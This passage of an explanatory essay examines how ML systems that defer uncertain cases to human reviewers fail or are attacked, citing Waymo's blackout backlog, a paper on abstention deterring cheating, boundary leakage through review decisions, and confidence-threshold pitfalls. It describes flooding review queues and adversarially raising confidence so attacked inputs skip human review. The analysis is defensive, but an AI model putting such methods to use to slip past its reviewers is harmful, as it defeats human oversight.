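Reviewers can also fall behind when nobody is attacking. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation rose sharply. The backlog delayed replies, and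 some of the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that at least three cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

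The surge also slowed the hotline that emergency crews use to get a stalled car moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Many minor requests can therefore delay urgent ones that depend on the same staff.

At a city hearing, a Waymo director said that the cars had handled the early stages of the blackout without many difficulties. As it continued into the evening, more cars asked for help, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Asking for help is reasonable for one car at a dark junction, but here hundreds of similar requests arriving together caused the trouble.

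Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars in early 2026, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That can be enough while requests are rare and unrelated. Suppose each request takes a minute, so the team can answer 70 a minute. Hardly anyone waits at 50 requests a minute, but at 90 the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than eight minutes to reach a person. Outsiders can't tell how close the real service runs to its limit, because none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often remote workers step in.

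A faster connection would not have solved this. Waymo's *Advice not control* gives a typical one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds for workers in the US and 250 for those abroad. How a car behaves while it waits matters more. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

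Waymo's main technical fix is to tell the cars about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also means people check fewer of the cars' decisions. Remote workers make mistakes too. All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

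An attacker would struggle to reproduce the event with posters, because each poster affects only the cars on its road. Online services are easier to flood, because one person can submit thousands of inputs from anywhere.

### How abstaining can discourage cheating

There is also a good theoretical case for deferral. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies people who change what a classifier sees to get a favourable decision. The operator announces a rule, including when the classifier will abstain, and applicants then decide whether to cheat. Applicants gain only if the system accepts them, so they gain nothing from an abstention.

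In their main example, applicants' true scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and an applicant deserves acceptance if their score is above 0. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant. An applicant who misreports a score loses more the further the report is from the truth, and loses more than 1 beyond a distance K. The operator loses 1 for each wrong decision and c for each abstention.

Take K = 1 and c = 0.3. If the operator accepts every reported score of 0 or more, all applicants between −1 and 0 report 0 and get in. They make up a quarter of the total, so the average loss is 0.25. If the operator instead abstains on reported scores between −1 and 1, unqualified applicants would have to raise their score by more than 1 to be accepted. That isn't worth it, so none of them cheat. The operator abstains on the quarter with scores between −1 and 0, and the average loss falls to 0.075. Qualified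 applicants between 0 and 1 have to exaggerate, because an honest report would get no decision.

Abstaining works less well when cheating is easy. At K = 3, it cuts the share of applicants who are unqualified and cheat from 50% to 25%. Those who still cheat have to move further, so the average amount of cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.625, but the operator's loss still falls from 0.5 to 0.325. Above K = 4, abstaining no longer reduces the loss.

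Alkarmi and colleagues also prove that an operator who chooses the best abstention rule never does worse than one who can't abstain, because never abstaining is one of the available rules. They show that an operator who expects cheating should abstain at least as much as one who doesn't.

Making small pixel changes is probably an easy way to cheat. Once an attacker has the tools, a change of 8/255 takes little more effort than one of 1/255, so a wider rejection zone is a weak deterrent. Spammers who must keep their advert readable, or fraudsters who must produce convincing documents, face difficulties closer to those the model assumes.

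The model also assigns every abstention the same penalty. In the queue example, each case up to the 600th takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but the 601st may go unread. Someone who wants to flood the reviewers gains from every abstention, so this deterrent does nothing against them.

### What an abstention reveals

An attacker can learn from the cases a system refuses to decide. Gaikwad considers a fraud filter that accepts transactions whose risk score is below a threshold and sends 30% of ordinary transactions to review. The filter could choose that 30% at random or by how close they are to the threshold.

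Suppose a fraudster already knows the threshold and submits transactions just below it. If the filter picks transactions for review at random, it accepts 70% of these, so the fraudster needs 1.4 attempts on average to get one accepted. If it reviews everything near the threshold, all of these attempts fail, so the usual practice of deferring uncertain cases is the better defence.

Reviewing cases near the threshold is worse than reviewing at random against a fraudster who doesn't know the threshold, because every review is a sign that the threshold is near. This hardly matters with a single risk score, since the fraudster can already find the threshold quickly from accept and reject decisions. It can matter a lot with more complicated classifiers. In the least favourable cases for the attacker, the number of queries needed to copy the classifier with an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε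 under random review, but only to log(1/ε) when reviews reveal the boundary. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% then takes ten times as many queries under random review, but only 1.5 times as many when reviews reveal the boundary. For some common types of classifier and data, the number of queries grows at about the same rate under both kinds of review.

Gaikwad also tested seven classification tasks and found that an attacker could need up to 200 times fewer queries. But that attacker received much more information than a notice of review, because the system also returned the nearest input with the opposite label, as some explanation tools do.

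The 30% limit applies only to ordinary traffic. An attacker who keeps probing near the threshold can get most of their queries sent to review, which could fill the queue even if they only meant to learn where the boundary is. The probing could also expose the attacker if reviewers notice many similar borderline cases from the same accounts.

### When a higher threshold makes accuracy worse

An operator who suspects an attack might raise the confidence threshold and defer more. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a condition for this to improve the accuracy of the remaining decisions. For any two thresholds, decisions on inputs that score between them must be no more accurate on average than decisions on inputs that score above the higher one. If a band of scores breaks this condition, raising the threshold past that band lowers accuracy.

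An OOD attack can create this problem. Suppose 9,000 signs score above 0.9, with 2% errors, and 4,000 of them score above 0.99, with 1% errors. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 halves the error rate. Now add 100 attacked logos that all score above 0.99. Raising the threshold still sends 5,000 more signs to reviewers, but none of the logos. The error rate therefore rises from 3.1% (280 errors in 9,100 decisions) to 3.4% (140 in 4,100).

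Doku's tests involved no attackers, but they show that confidence can mislead even on ordinary data. The method worked well when uncertainty came from missing information, such as when a film recommendation service had a new user, but did poorly when people's tastes changed. A score based on the number of past ratings then broke the condition three times, as often as abstaining at random. Measuring disagreement among several models, or accounting for how recent the data was, reduced this to one or two times.

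A separate model trained to spot exceptional cases did not solve the problem either. Its AUROC fell from about 0.71 on the training data to about 0.62 on later or otherwise different data. A deferral rule that worked in the developers' tests may therefore need retesting, even if nobody has attacked it.

### Checks that do not use the model's score

When a system uses only the model's confidence to decide whether to defer, as CoDoC does, an attacker has just one number to change. Adding a different kind of check would mean the attacker had to defeat that too. *Learning to Verify* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier work on rejection, and favours comparing how different models behave over relying on one confidence estimate.

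A second check helps more if it fails on different inputs from the first. If two checks each miss 10% of attacked logos and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same logos, 10% still get past both. Two networks trained on similar data often share weaknesses, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. A map of road signs or a hash made by a scanner is harder to defeat with the same change to the pixels.

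Random audits don't depend on the score, so changing an image can't affect whether the audit picks it. In the queue example, the attack on all 100 OOD inputs frees about 100 places in the review queue. If reviewers fill those places with randomly chosen accepted inputs, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one attacked logo that day and a chance above 99% within a week. The audit comes too late for most of the logos already accepted, but the operator would learn that the quiet day was an attack.

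Flooding needs a different remedy, because extra checks can create extra cases. An operator could limit how many reviews each account can trigger, group near-identical inputs, and reserve some reviewers for urgent cases and audits. The operator also has to decide in advance what happens to a case that nobody reads. A payment or an uploaded picture can usually wait until the next day, but a car at a junction needs a safe way to proceed or get out of the road if no reviewer answers.
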